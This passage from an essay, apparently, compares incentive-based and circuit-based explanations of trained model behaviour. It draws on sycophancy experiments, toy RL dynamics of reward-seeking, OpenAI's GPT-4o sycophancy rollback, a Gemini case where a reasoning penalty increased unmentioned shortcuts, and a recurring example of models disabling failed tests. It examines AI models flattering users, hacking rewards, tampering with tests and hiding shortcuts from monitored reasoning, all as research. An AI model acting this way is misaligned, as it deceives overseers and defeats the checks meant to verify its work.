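Soubki and colleagues first trained a table of probabilities instead of a neural network. The table covered 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some pairs also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The reward function was identical in every case, so someone who knew only that function could not have predicted which way the trait would go.

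Next, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each question came with a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B", except in one training condition that had no hints. In the other conditions, the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. To measure sycophancy, the researchers tested the model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and recorded how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it. A score of 0 means the hint makes no difference, and 1 means the model always copies it.

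Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, the hint's effect stayed near zero. The Price equation's running total came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

One could have predicted where the change would occur. With four options, a blind guess is right 25 percent of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time doubles the score of a model that can't do the arithmetic. The model had to answer in at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room to work through the problem. A model that could reliably do the sums in that space would have had much less to gain from copying. In the 10 percent condition, avoiding the hinted option would have raised a guessing model's chance of being right from 25 to 30 percent. Yet the effect of the hint stayed near zero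 there too, so a small incentive doesn't always produce the behavior it favors, at least within 100 updates.

Changing the accuracy of the hints moved sycophancy from almost none to almost complete, while the three seeds in each condition gave similar results. This is good evidence for an incentive explanation by the test of conditional irrelevance. The experiment covers only one small model, so it does not show whether the result holds for other sizes or architectures.

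A third experiment applied the equation to activations. The researchers trained the model Qwen3.5-2B-Base on math word problems and tracked 15 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many candidate features. Before training, five of these features were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five with neither. The first group generally became more active and the second less, while the third stayed roughly level. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The researchers kept the transmission term at zero by freezing the part of the network where they measured the features, which they concede may be impractical in realistic training.

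Soubki and colleagues never needed to know what the 15 features represented, so it is possible to follow how selection acts on a model's internals without understanding them. But 0.98 is less impressive as a prediction than it sounds, because the equation is true by definition and calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update. They describe the equation as accounting, not forecasting. Forecasting would also require a rule for deriving ω from the reward and the current weights.

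### When two behaviors earn the same reward

The research group Geodesic worked through one such rule in a toy model of reinforcement learning. The model chooses among a few behaviors. Each behavior i has an adjustable score θᵢ, a probability πᵢ that grows with this score, and a reward rᵢ. If r̄ is the average reward, training changes the scores at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

A behavior's score therefore rises faster when the behavior is better than average, but also when it is already common, because common behaviors come up more often in training. Now suppose that behaviors 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, r, and a third earns less. The gap between the first two changes at the rate

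d(θ₁ − θ₂)/dt = (π₁ − π₂) · (r − r̄)

If behavior 1 starts out more likely, the right-hand side is positive and the gap keeps growing. In Geodesic's simulations, the likelier behavior eventually dominates. In the simple selection step from the flattery example, two behaviors with equal rewards would grow by the same factor, so their ratio would never change. The two rules give different results for the same reward, and the choice of rule is part of the optimizer, which the training incentive excludes.

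Real training estimates these changes from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic started the two behaviors at equal probabilities and sampled attempts at random, some runs ended with mostly one behavior and some with mostly the other. The runs differed less with larger batches and smaller steps. Run C may differ from runs A and B for the same reason, since whichever way of passing the tests a run happens to try more often at the beginning could become its main one.

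Unequal rewards make the incentive more decisive, but its effect can take time to appear. In another simulation, the model can solve only 80 percent of the problems, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, while a hack that always works earns 1. If both start out equally likely, the model learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to make honest attempts and turns to the hack only after much more training. Without sampling noise, this toy model always reaches the highest reward in the end, so the reward explains its final behavior. If training stops earlier, as it may well do in practice, the starting point explains what a developer sees.

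Geodesic presents these results as aids to intuition and warns that language models may behave differently. There is some evidence that language models behave similarly in part. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on various mixtures of data and then applied reinforcement learning for mathematics. The models tended to settle on one output style they had learned earlier and amplify it. Models of different sizes trained on the same mixture settled on different styles, which counts against the claim that one incentive produces the same behavior at every size, at least for a feature of behavior that does not affect the reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point in terms of exploration, since training can only reward or penalize what the model tries.

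### Varied training and reward-seeking

A model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward, by learning a separate trick for each kind of task. Or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that on every task. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to study when training leads to the second strategy, and finds that variety in the training tasks favors it.

The toy model sorts every attempt into one of two types, depending on whether the AI reasoned about the grader. Three kinds of quantity determine the outcome. Skill is how well each type of attempt currently scores, and both types can eventually reach a perfect score. Learnability is how fast each skill improves with practice, and a skill gets more practice the more often the AI uses it. Transfer is how much an improvement on one kind of task carries over to another.

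With a single kind of task, reasoning about the grader can win if it starts out more successful and the local trick doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster than the trick. Adding more kinds of task has the same effect as speeding up learning, especially for the strategy that transfers best. Suppose an improvement in reasoning about the grader carries over to every other kind of task at half strength, and an improvement in a local trick carries over at one hundredth. If the transfers add up, as the toy model assumes, then going from 1 kind of task to 101 multiplies the rate of learning by 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51 for reasoning about the grader and by 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 for the local trick.

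This can compensate for a very low starting probability. The essay calculates how many kinds of task it takes for reward-seeking attempts to dominate after training when they start out more successful. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies that number by about the same factor. Simulations with tasks that differed in difficulty and similarity gave the same qualitative result, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage in skill on average and transferred at least as well as the local tricks.

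The prediction depends mostly on those two conditions, and neither is a fact about the reward. The variety of tasks is part of the training incentive, but transfer depends on how the network generalizes. Researchers can measure transfer without studying circuits, by training a network on some tasks and testing it on others, so the explanation keeps its methodological autonomy. It is harder to argue that internal detail would add nothing, since transfer between two tasks presumably depends largely on whether they use the same parts of the network.

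The essay lists several assumptions that its author considers unrealistic. One is that getting better at doing a task directly does nothing to improve reward-seeking attempts at it, although a model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to do the task. One commenter objected that each skill takes up some of a model's resources. If reasoning about the grader sits on top of a local skill that the model needs anyway, training puts little pressure on the model to develop both. Another way to state the objection is that arithmetic also transfers widely, so the argument favors general skills of every kind, not reward-seeking in particular.

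The essay proposes testing the theory by fine-tuning language models so that reasoning about the grader gives them a known advantage, then training them on one task at a time and on many together. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting level when there are more tasks. According to the essay, existing training runs are too complicated to check the assumptions one by one.

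Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make traits more common. It too predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across tasks. The researchers verified the framework on several training pipelines and models. As with the Price equation, a decomposition can be accurate for every measured run, but forecasting still requires further assumptions about transfer. Attempts to detect reward-seeking in trained models have so far given mixed results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs of it in an OpenAI model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to reproduce the effect in an open one.

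### Two investigations that stopped at the incentive

Developers also use incentive explanations to diagnose problems in real models. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become excessively flattering. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and noted that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers.

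This could happen even if the main signal still penalized flattery. Suppose the main signal scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than plain ones, and user ratings score them 0.5 higher. If the developer gives the main signal a weight of 0.6 and the ratings a weight of 0.4, flattering answers score higher overall by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.02. The advantage is tiny, but over many updates training now pushes the model toward flattery instead of away from it.

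Withdrawing the update brought back the earlier behavior, which is strong evidence that something in the update was responsible. It doesn't show which part, because OpenAI withdrew them all at once. OpenAI also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. Isolating the effect of the ratings would require training the same model with and without them and changing nothing else, and OpenAI's published account includes no such comparison. The incentive described there is plausible and fits the timing. OpenAI's tests before the release had missed the problem. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy.

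Google's case involves a more specific change to the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it acts or answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so the drop doesn't show that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

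Suppose, to use invented numbers, that honest work on a task earns an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut earns 1, and training now subtracts 0.5 if the model discusses the shortcut. A shortcut the model discusses then earns 0.5, less than honest work, while one it doesn't mention still earns 1. The penalty therefore discourages the model from discussing shortcuts but not from taking them. We can predict this before training and check it afterward by comparing what the model wrote with what it did, without analyzing its circuits.

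This evidence is more direct than OpenAI's because the explanation specifies a penalty and the behavior changed in the way such a penalty favors. It still comes from a single training run, and the reward doesn't explain the size of the change by itself. That also depends on whether the model can carry out a shortcut without first writing down the plan. If it can't, honest work is its best option under the same penalty, and the penalty works as its designers intended.

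## The case that circuit explanations generalize too

The second step of the four-step argument for incentive explanations fails if models that behave alike also work alike inside. Many interpretability researchers expect they do.

### *Zoom In* and the universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three claims about neural networks, which it called speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits that researchers can study rigorously, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The last claim is the universality hypothesis. Earlier work had found that different networks can develop highly correlated neurons, and *Zoom In* extended the idea to the connections between neurons.

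Their main example was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the family covers every orientation. As a picture rotates, the detector it activates gradually stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts. A curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights between them are arranged in a curve, so short matching pieces at each point along the arc excite the later neuron. Curves in the opposite orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues also used this account to set a curve detector's weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

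The researchers found curve detectors in three other networks with different architectures: AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. All four networks also had high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. These seem to help a network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They are the more striking case because the researchers hadn't expected them and were confused by them at first. A few simple features also appeared in models trained on Places365, a set of pictures of places, instead of the usual ImageNet photographs.

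Olah and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures, so a correlation between neurons in two models doesn't show that the neurons detect the same thing. A proper test would characterize several features in many models and then check whether the same weights connect them in each.

They thought circuit research would have to change if universality turned out to be false, but that it wouldn't collapse. If every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins, biologists might study only the cells of a few important species. Interpretability researchers would similarly have to focus on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these don't change every year. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual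 features and use it on each new model.

A defender of incentive explanations can answer that all these networks learned to classify photographs, so a shared incentive explains the shared features. But Places365 uses different labels from ImageNet, so an account of the curve circuit covers models that an explanation based on ImageNet's labels does not. The defender can describe the incentive more broadly, as classifying photographs, but circuit explanations can be broadened too. The defender's better answer is that curve detectors are very simple parts. Two models could share thousands of such features and still connect them differently to produce a complex behavior like tampering with tests.

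### Why hard tasks might leave few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, offer a reason to expect convergence, which they call the contravariance principle. They count task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. If S(A) is the set of networks that solve A, then

S(A) ⊆ S(B)

Far fewer networks can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories than can distinguish two simple shapes on a gray background, so two networks that succeed at the harder task are more likely to have important features in common. As evidence, Cao and Yamins cite the finding that networks trained only to categorize pictures, without any brain recordings, predict the responses of neurons in several visual areas of the primate brain better than untrained or shallower networks do.

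Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology. It limits the number of solutions, but fewer solutions aren't necessarily more alike. Suppose ten circuits solve an easy task, nine of them nearly identical and one very different. A harder task could eliminate eight of the similar ones and leave two that have little in common. Cao and Yamins also acknowledge that when a task isn't very demanding, a system's structure may depend mostly on its history.

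In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove theorems that supply part of what the tautology lacks. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations into the other's. Strong alignment requires individual units to match, apart from their order and scale. Weak alignment alone allows the units to differ, because a linear map can mix them. But each unit also applies a nonlinear function such as max(z, 0), which bends where the unit's input z crosses zero, and a linear map plus a constant can't remove that bend. If the two networks' units bend in different places, and the next layer depends on those bends, the networks can't be weakly aligned at both layers.

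It follows that if two networks are exactly weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then at the earlier one

share of matching units ≥ m/d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest units a network of this design can use there to solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 800, at least 80 percent of them match.

Another theorem is that if two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at their last layer, their earlier layers are strongly aligned, except for a set of networks with zero volume. The result is more limited for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Yamins and Nayebi find matching components inside the attention and feedforward parts of each layer, but only weak alignment in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer.

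They leave two assumptions for future work, that real networks are close to minimal and that training doesn't steer them toward the exceptional cases. For the coding model, the requirement that the last layers agree is at least as important. Learning to predict text pushes models toward this agreement, because the training data largely determine how probable each next word should be. Rewarding models for passing tests doesn't, because a model that edits the tests and a model that recognizes their inputs earn the same reward with different outputs. Disabling a test is also usually much easier than repairing a program, and easy tasks have many solutions. The contravariance principle therefore gives more reason to expect shared circuits for reading code than for tampering with tests. Models may build their tampering circuits from common features but connect them differently.

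Contravariance also supports incentive explanations. If a task is so demanding that only one kind of circuit can perform it, then the task explains the circuit. Cao and Yamins argue, for example, that the brain's visual areas respond as they do because recognizing objects requires it. On this view, the incentive explains both what the model does and how. However, anyone who argues this way must give up the claim that mechanisms vary, and with it the argument that incentive explanations cover more cases. Cao and Yamins's explanation also relies on the architecture, which is not part of the training incentive.

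### Comparing behavior and circuits at the same grain

Some apparent differences between mechanisms may come from describing them in more detail than the behavior they produce. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, make this objection to Putnam's example of hunger. Humans and octopuses share hunger only under a very abstract description, since they look for different foods in different ways. Philosophers who described hunger coarsely and brains finely were bound to find one mental state with many physical bases. Coarse descriptions make both the hunger and the brains look similar across species, while fine descriptions show differences in both. In their 1999 journal article of the same name, they call the mismatch in detail a methodological error.

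People who think circuit explanations generalize point out that neuroscientists routinely rely on similarities between brains. When Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cerebral cortex in the early twentieth century, he studied 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same number in each. Brain-imaging studies average results over many people, which would cancel out the signal if everyone's brain performed the task in a different place.

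On Bechtel and Mundale's view, runs A and B are not a case of one behavior with two mechanisms under either a coarse or a fine description. The two models share a mechanism when described coarsely, and when described finely they differ in behavior as well as mechanism, because they respond differently to an error message that points into the program.

*Testing Multiple Realizability* replies that similarities among mammal brains don't show that a function requires the shared structure, because mammals inherited much of that structure from common ancestors. It argues that the relevant evidence comes from traits that evolved independently. Likewise, two models trained from the same pretrained language model may share a circuit simply because both inherited it. The curve detectors in AlexNet and VGG19 are better evidence of convergence, since they formed in separate training runs.

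It is also unclear what it means to describe a behavior and a mechanism at the same grain. The blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* observes that one can narrow vision to color vision and then to three-color vision, but that finding matching steps for brain cells is hard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that interpreting a network always requires choosing a level of precision and a way to measure it, and that the choice depends on the interpreter's goal. The coarse description is enough for a developer deciding whether to lock the test files, but one who wants to stop the tampering by altering activations needs the fine description, because subtracting a test-file direction would do nothing in run B. So Bechtel and Mundale are right that a mismatch in grain can make mechanisms look more varied than they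 are, but matching the grain doesn't guarantee that the variety will disappear.

### Which differences count

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro try to specify what a genuine case of multiple realization would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their account through several versions. Its main conditions are roughly these:

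1. The two systems perform the same function, as the higher-level science classifies functions.
2. The lower-level science classifies their mechanisms as different.
3. The differences between the mechanisms help to explain how each system performs the shared function.
4. The differences don't merely correspond to differences in how the systems perform it.

An experiment on ferrets illustrates the last condition. Researchers rerouted nerve fibers from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could still see, but noticeably worse than normal ferrets. Polger and Shapiro don't accept this as a case of one function with two mechanisms, because the unusual wiring came with a difference in vision. They do accept camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects as such a case.

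Runs A and B satisfy all four conditions on the training tasks. Both models disable failed checks about equally often, but one finds the check with a test-file feature and the other with a copying head. If we include tasks whose error messages point into the program, the two models behave differently, and the case becomes more like the ferret case. Researchers therefore need to state which tasks define a behavior, and measure it on all of them, before claiming that two models produce the same behavior in different ways.

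The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the fourth condition would probably exclude many cases of robustness in biology, where a system keeps working after its parts change. A defender of incentive explanations could similarly object that if one model tampers on 28 percent of tasks and another on 33 percent, the difference hardly matters to someone who wants to know why either tampers at all. But this objection applies only to small differences. If the rates were 5 and 60 percent, whatever caused the gap would be a large part of what needs explaining.

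### What models with different circuits have in common

Even if the circuits differ, two arguments from the philosophy of mind suggest that this does little to support incentive explanations, because a category whose members work in very different ways isn't much use to science.

Shapiro argued in 2000 that multiple realizability faces a dilemma. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one remove corks the same way, so they don't count as two mechanisms. If two devices do work differently, there may be few interesting laws that apply to both. All mousetraps can catch mice, but Shapiro calls generalizations like this "numbingly dull". Among trained models, two networks whose features match after a rotation are like the two corkscrews. Runs A and B differ in a way that matters, but then disabling tests may be all they have in common.

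The two runs share more than this suggests. Locking the test files during training would prevent the tampering in both, which is a useful generalization about how the behavior arises. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio is interesting too, although it covers species whose mechanisms of sex determination have little in common.

The philosopher Ken Aizawa adds that two systems can perform exactly the same function if the differences between their parts cancel out. Suppose a model edits a test when two signals add up to at least 4. In one model, recognizing a test file contributes 3 and the location in the error message contributes 1. In another, they contribute 1 and 3. As long as both signals occur together, the two models edit tests on the same tasks.

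Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that a mental state with many physical bases is not a proper scientific kind, because what we learn from some instances may not apply to the rest. He compared such states to jade, which is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade we have tested is jadeite, we have learned little about nephrite. Kim thought a mental state with many physical bases would have the same defect, because each instance of it has only the causal powers of its physical basis.

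Colin Klein, another philosopher, similarly argues that few discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass. "Models that tamper" may be a category like "brittle materials". If so, models like A and models like B need separate explanations, and the variety of circuits counts against a general explanation of tampering. If the circuits are alike, an explanation of one covers every model. In both cases, multiple realizability doesn't favor explanations based on incentives over those based on circuits.

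The example of temperature suggests that Kim's conclusion is too strong. Temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but in a solid it has a different microscopic basis, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Yet we can learn from gases that heat flows from hotter things to colder ones and expect the same of solids. Klein also rejects Kim's assumption that every scientific explanation must cite kinds with a single physical basis.

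Training provides a further reason for doubt. Nothing selected jadeite and nephrite for their color, whereas the reward favored tampering in every run where the model tried it. A developer who has seen tampering in ten runs can reasonably expect it in an eleventh run with the same recipe. Assuming that a method for removing the behavior from one model will work on the others is much riskier, because the reward didn't favor any particular circuit. How far a finding generalizes depends on whether training selected for what it describes.

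### Breadth and depth

Even if incentive explanations cover more models, circuit explanations may give more detail about each one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober (1999) replied to Putnam that science seeks depth as well as breadth, and that no objective rule makes one better than the other. A developer might use an incentive explanation to predict tampering on about 30 percent of hard tasks in each of twenty models. A circuit explanation of one model could show which tasks those will be, and which internal signal to monitor for warning before the model edits a file.

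Sober also argues that multiple realizability presupposes a special role for the lower level. Anyone who says that different physical states can produce the same mental state assumes that the physical state determines the mental one. If, in addition, every physical event has a physical cause, physics can in principle explain every individual event, and no other science can. Sober calls this "reductionism of a sort".

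The analogous claim about neural networks is easier to defend than the one about minds, because a model's weights and input fix the probability of every output. So every case of tampering has a lower-level explanation, even one that arose by chance in a single run and that the reward did not encourage. Incentive explanations exist only where the reward made a difference. As a group, lower-level explanations therefore cover more cases, although each may apply to only one model.

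But the full set of weights determines the outputs, not the much smaller circuit that a researcher picks out. A calculation through billions of weights would predict each edit to a test file, but like a description of every particle in Putnam's peg and board, it would include too much irrelevant detail. Sober's argument shows that a lower-level explanation always exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find a short one or that it would resemble the explanation for the next model.

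## The case that the two explanations answer different questions

Pluralists say the two kinds of explanation answer different questions, so it makes no sense to compare them by counting how many cases each covers. "Why do models trained this way tamper with tests?" is a different question from "Why did this model tamper on this input?", and a good answer to one doesn't compete with a good answer to the other.

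### Contrastive why-questions

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can ask why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, uses this example to argue that why-questions have the underlying form

Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?

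Here P is the fact that needs explaining and X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives. A good answer favors P over the others. Suppose a mother asks why only her eldest son has paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. The answer is that he has untreated syphilis and his brothers don't. But if everyone in his country club also has untreated syphilis, his syphilis doesn't explain why he has paresis and they don't.

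In the coding example, the reward plays the same role as the syphilis. The reward for tampering explains why models trained on editable tests tamper and models trained on locked ones don't. It doesn't explain why the model from run A tampered on this task but repaired the program on others, because the model has the same training history on every task. The model tampered on this task because its earlier repairs had failed and it had come across a test file, which together activated its tampering circuit.

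People often talk past each other because they have different contrasts in mind. Alan Garfinkel illustrated this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* calls apocryphal. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs at all, but Sutton explains why he robs banks and not other places. Similarly, a developer may ask why a model tampers instead of fixing the bug, and an interpretability researcher may answer that an attention head copied a line number from the error message. This explains why the model edited that line and not another.

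Sometimes a question that seems to be about one thing calls for an explanation of a larger system. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, discusses Garfinkel's example of a teacher who decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her final was the best and the teacher allowed only one. The fact that her final was original and thoughtful doesn't explain the grade, since other students' finals may have been too. Some training rules also grade on a curve. In Geodesic's toy model, an honest attempt that earns 0.8 becomes more likely while the average reward is 0.7, but the same attempt becomes less likely once successful hacks have raised the average to 0.9.

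Context also determines which kind of factor is relevant. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks why the porch light is on, and his son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but it answers his question if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit. Someone who asks "Why does the model tamper?" may similarly want to know the behavior's history or its mechanism.

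### Ultimate causes, proximate causes and parts

Biologists have a standard version of this division. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, distinguished functional biologists, who ask how an organism works, from evolutionary biologists, who ask why it came to be that way. His example was a warbler in New Hampshire that began flying south on the night of August 25. The ultimate causes were that it eats insects and would have starved there in winter, and that its species had evolved to respond to the right cues. Proximate causes are immediate influences, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in a bird's brain. The danger of starving explains why warblers migrate, but only a proximate cause can explain why this one left in late August and not in July.

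Mayr thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side was discussing proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, he also used the distinction to argue that research on whole organisms was still relevant. Pluralism gives a similar reason to study both training incentives and circuits, since progress on one doesn't make the other redundant.

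Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Haslanger also discusses, fits a trained model more closely. Suppose Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause, and it explains why he stands at that moment. The structuring cause is that he is her subject and follows the etiquette, which explains why her entrance makes him stand rather than clap or take off his hat. For the coding model, the failed test is the triggering cause. The training reward is a structuring cause because it helps explain why a failed test leads the model to edit the test instead of the program.

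The circuit is the process that connects the failed test to the edit. The philosopher Carl Craver developed an influential account of such constitutive explanations, mostly using examples from neuroscience. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behavior if changing the part changes the behavior and prompting the behavior changes the part. Run A's test-file feature meets both conditions. Subtracting it makes tampering rarer, and the feature activates when the model is given a task on which it tampers. The reward fails the first condition, because changing the scoring rule after training does not affect the finished model. Khalifa's *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* lists Craver's account among the contrastive ones, so a circuit explanation also needs a stated alternative, such as the tasks on which the model repairs the program.

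However, the answers to two different questions can depend on each other. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) agree that Mayr's distinction prevents confusion but argue that proximate causes often influence selection. The ultimate explanation of the peacock's tail is that peahens preferred such tails. But that preference works through individual peahens' choices, which depend on how they develop, and it evolves along with the tail. Reinforcement learning has this kind of feedback because the model itself produces the attempts that training rewards. If run B began with an attention head that was good at copying line numbers, the model probably tried rewriting the failed line early on, and the reward then made this more common. A full account of why training produced the tampering would have to include that head.

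Laland and colleagues also suggest that natural selection may get too much credit for some famous cases of convergence. Separate populations of African cichlid fish evolved strikingly similar traits, perhaps partly because they inherited the same developmental system. Likewise, models fine-tuned from one language model may all tamper partly because of what they inherited from it, so their shared behavior is weaker evidence that the incentive causes tampering than it seems.

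### Breadth across models and breadth within one model

The dispute over which explanation is more general conflates two kinds of generality. An explanation can be general because it applies to many models, or because it predicts what one model will do on many inputs and under many interventions.

Suppose that of twenty models trained with editable tests, ten work like run A, six like run B and four like run C, which recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Run A's circuit explains ten models. It predicts that each will tamper less if a test file has a name its test-file feature doesn't recognize, or if a researcher subtracts the feature. "It disables tests that it cannot pass" describes sixteen models but makes neither prediction. "It earned reward for passing tests that it could edit" applies to all twenty but doesn't settle whether a given model edits the tests or recognizes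 their inputs. Each successive explanation covers more models but predicts less about each one. A complete list of run A's weights covers every input but only one model.

The two kinds of breadth don't always conflict. If all twenty models had the same circuit, an explanation based on it would be broad in both ways.

An influential view in philosophy is that an explanation is better the more what-if questions it can answer. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, points out that higher-level explanations always do badly by this standard, because they mention fewer of the things an outcome depends on. That is a problem for "it disables tests that it cannot pass", which is a less detailed description of the same finished model. It is less of a problem for incentive explanations, which answer some questions that no description of a finished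 model can, such as what would have happened if the developer had locked the test files during training. Neither kind of explanation answers all the questions that the other does, so counting what-if questions does not clearly favor either.

### What circuits can reveal about incentives

Even if the two questions are different, researchers may not be able to study one and safely ignore the other. McGrath and Russin reject the argument that multiple realizability lets researchers study a function without studying its mechanisms, because it also assumes that if a particular mechanism isn't essential to a function, studying that mechanism can't be essential to studying the function.

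Their chess example, in which the matching pieces in the front row are a clue to the rules, shows what is wrong with this principle. Such details help when we can interpret them in terms of what the pieces do, regardless of how many other kinds of pieces would have worked.

McGrath and Russin find the same mistake on both sides of an older debate. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks at best implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already study, so psychologists could ignore them. Bechtel and Mundale started from the fact that neuroscience has taught psychologists a great deal, and concluded that mental states are not multiply realized. Both arguments assume that multiple realizability makes the lower level irrelevant. Without that assumption, circuit research could still be useful even if researchers found ten different tampering circuits, and a useful discovery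 about one circuit doesn't show that every model has it.

A developer can read the code that computes the reward, but outsiders often have to infer what was rewarded, because companies often release models without publishing the details of their training. Suppose an outside researcher sees a coding model tamper with tests. Training may have rewarded passing the tests, or human raters may have rewarded fixes that looked convincing. If the researcher finds that the tampering depends on a feature that predicts whether a test script will report success, and that features related to a human reader have no effect, the first explanation becomes more likely.

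The inference is less secure than in chess. A pawn's shape is a clue to the pawn's own role, but a circuit is only a later effect of the reward, and different rewards could have produced the same circuit. The researcher could check the guess by training small models under each candidate reward and seeing which ones tamper. McGrath and Russin also acknowledge that there may be other reasons to study the higher level on its own. One could be that training several small models takes fewer resources than tracing a circuit in a large one.

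### Matching the explanation to the remedy

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defends explanatory pluralism, the view that scientific understanding often requires several models that serve different aims, and applies it to the problem of dividing a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into candidate features, find more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features, but the paper questions whether there is a single true division. It proposes judging each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

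Their argument is about different descriptions of a model's internals, so extending it to training incentives is a further step. But one can judge incentive explanations by the same standard. Haslanger gives an example of how a broad explanation can be more useful for intervening. She throws her dog a ball with a treat inside, and the ball rolls down a hill into a gully. Tracing the treat's exact path would explain where it ended up. But saying that it was inside a ball that rolled downhill also shows how to prevent this, by throwing the ball in another direction or catching it.

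A developer planning the next model can change the reward. Locking the test files makes tampering useless in every training run, whatever circuits develop. A model can still earn a 1 by recognizing the test inputs, as in run C. The developer can predict this from the reward alone and hide some of the tests from the model.

Changing the reward has no effect on a model already in use unless the developer trains it again, so circuit explanations are more useful here. In run A, engineers could subtract the test-file feature or set an alarm for when it and the feature for failed repairs are active together. In run B, they would have to monitor or alter the copying head.

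Some remedies require neither explanation. A company that uses the model can lock its test files or review every edit to them. This works for both A and B because it depends only on what the models do.

Combining the two explanations often works better than choosing one. Knowing the incentive helps researchers decide where to look for a tampering circuit, such as on hard tasks where the model can edit the tests. Knowing the circuit helps when a change to the reward has unintended effects. After Google's accidental penalty, a model openly discussed fewer shortcuts but may not have taken fewer. A developer who knew the circuit could check whether it was still active after such a change. Williams and colleagues add that careful studies of behavior, especially of unusual cases and breakdowns, can help identify mechanisms. For example, giving the models from runs A and B an error message that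 points into the program could distinguish them before anyone examines their activations.

### When both explanations predict the same thing differently

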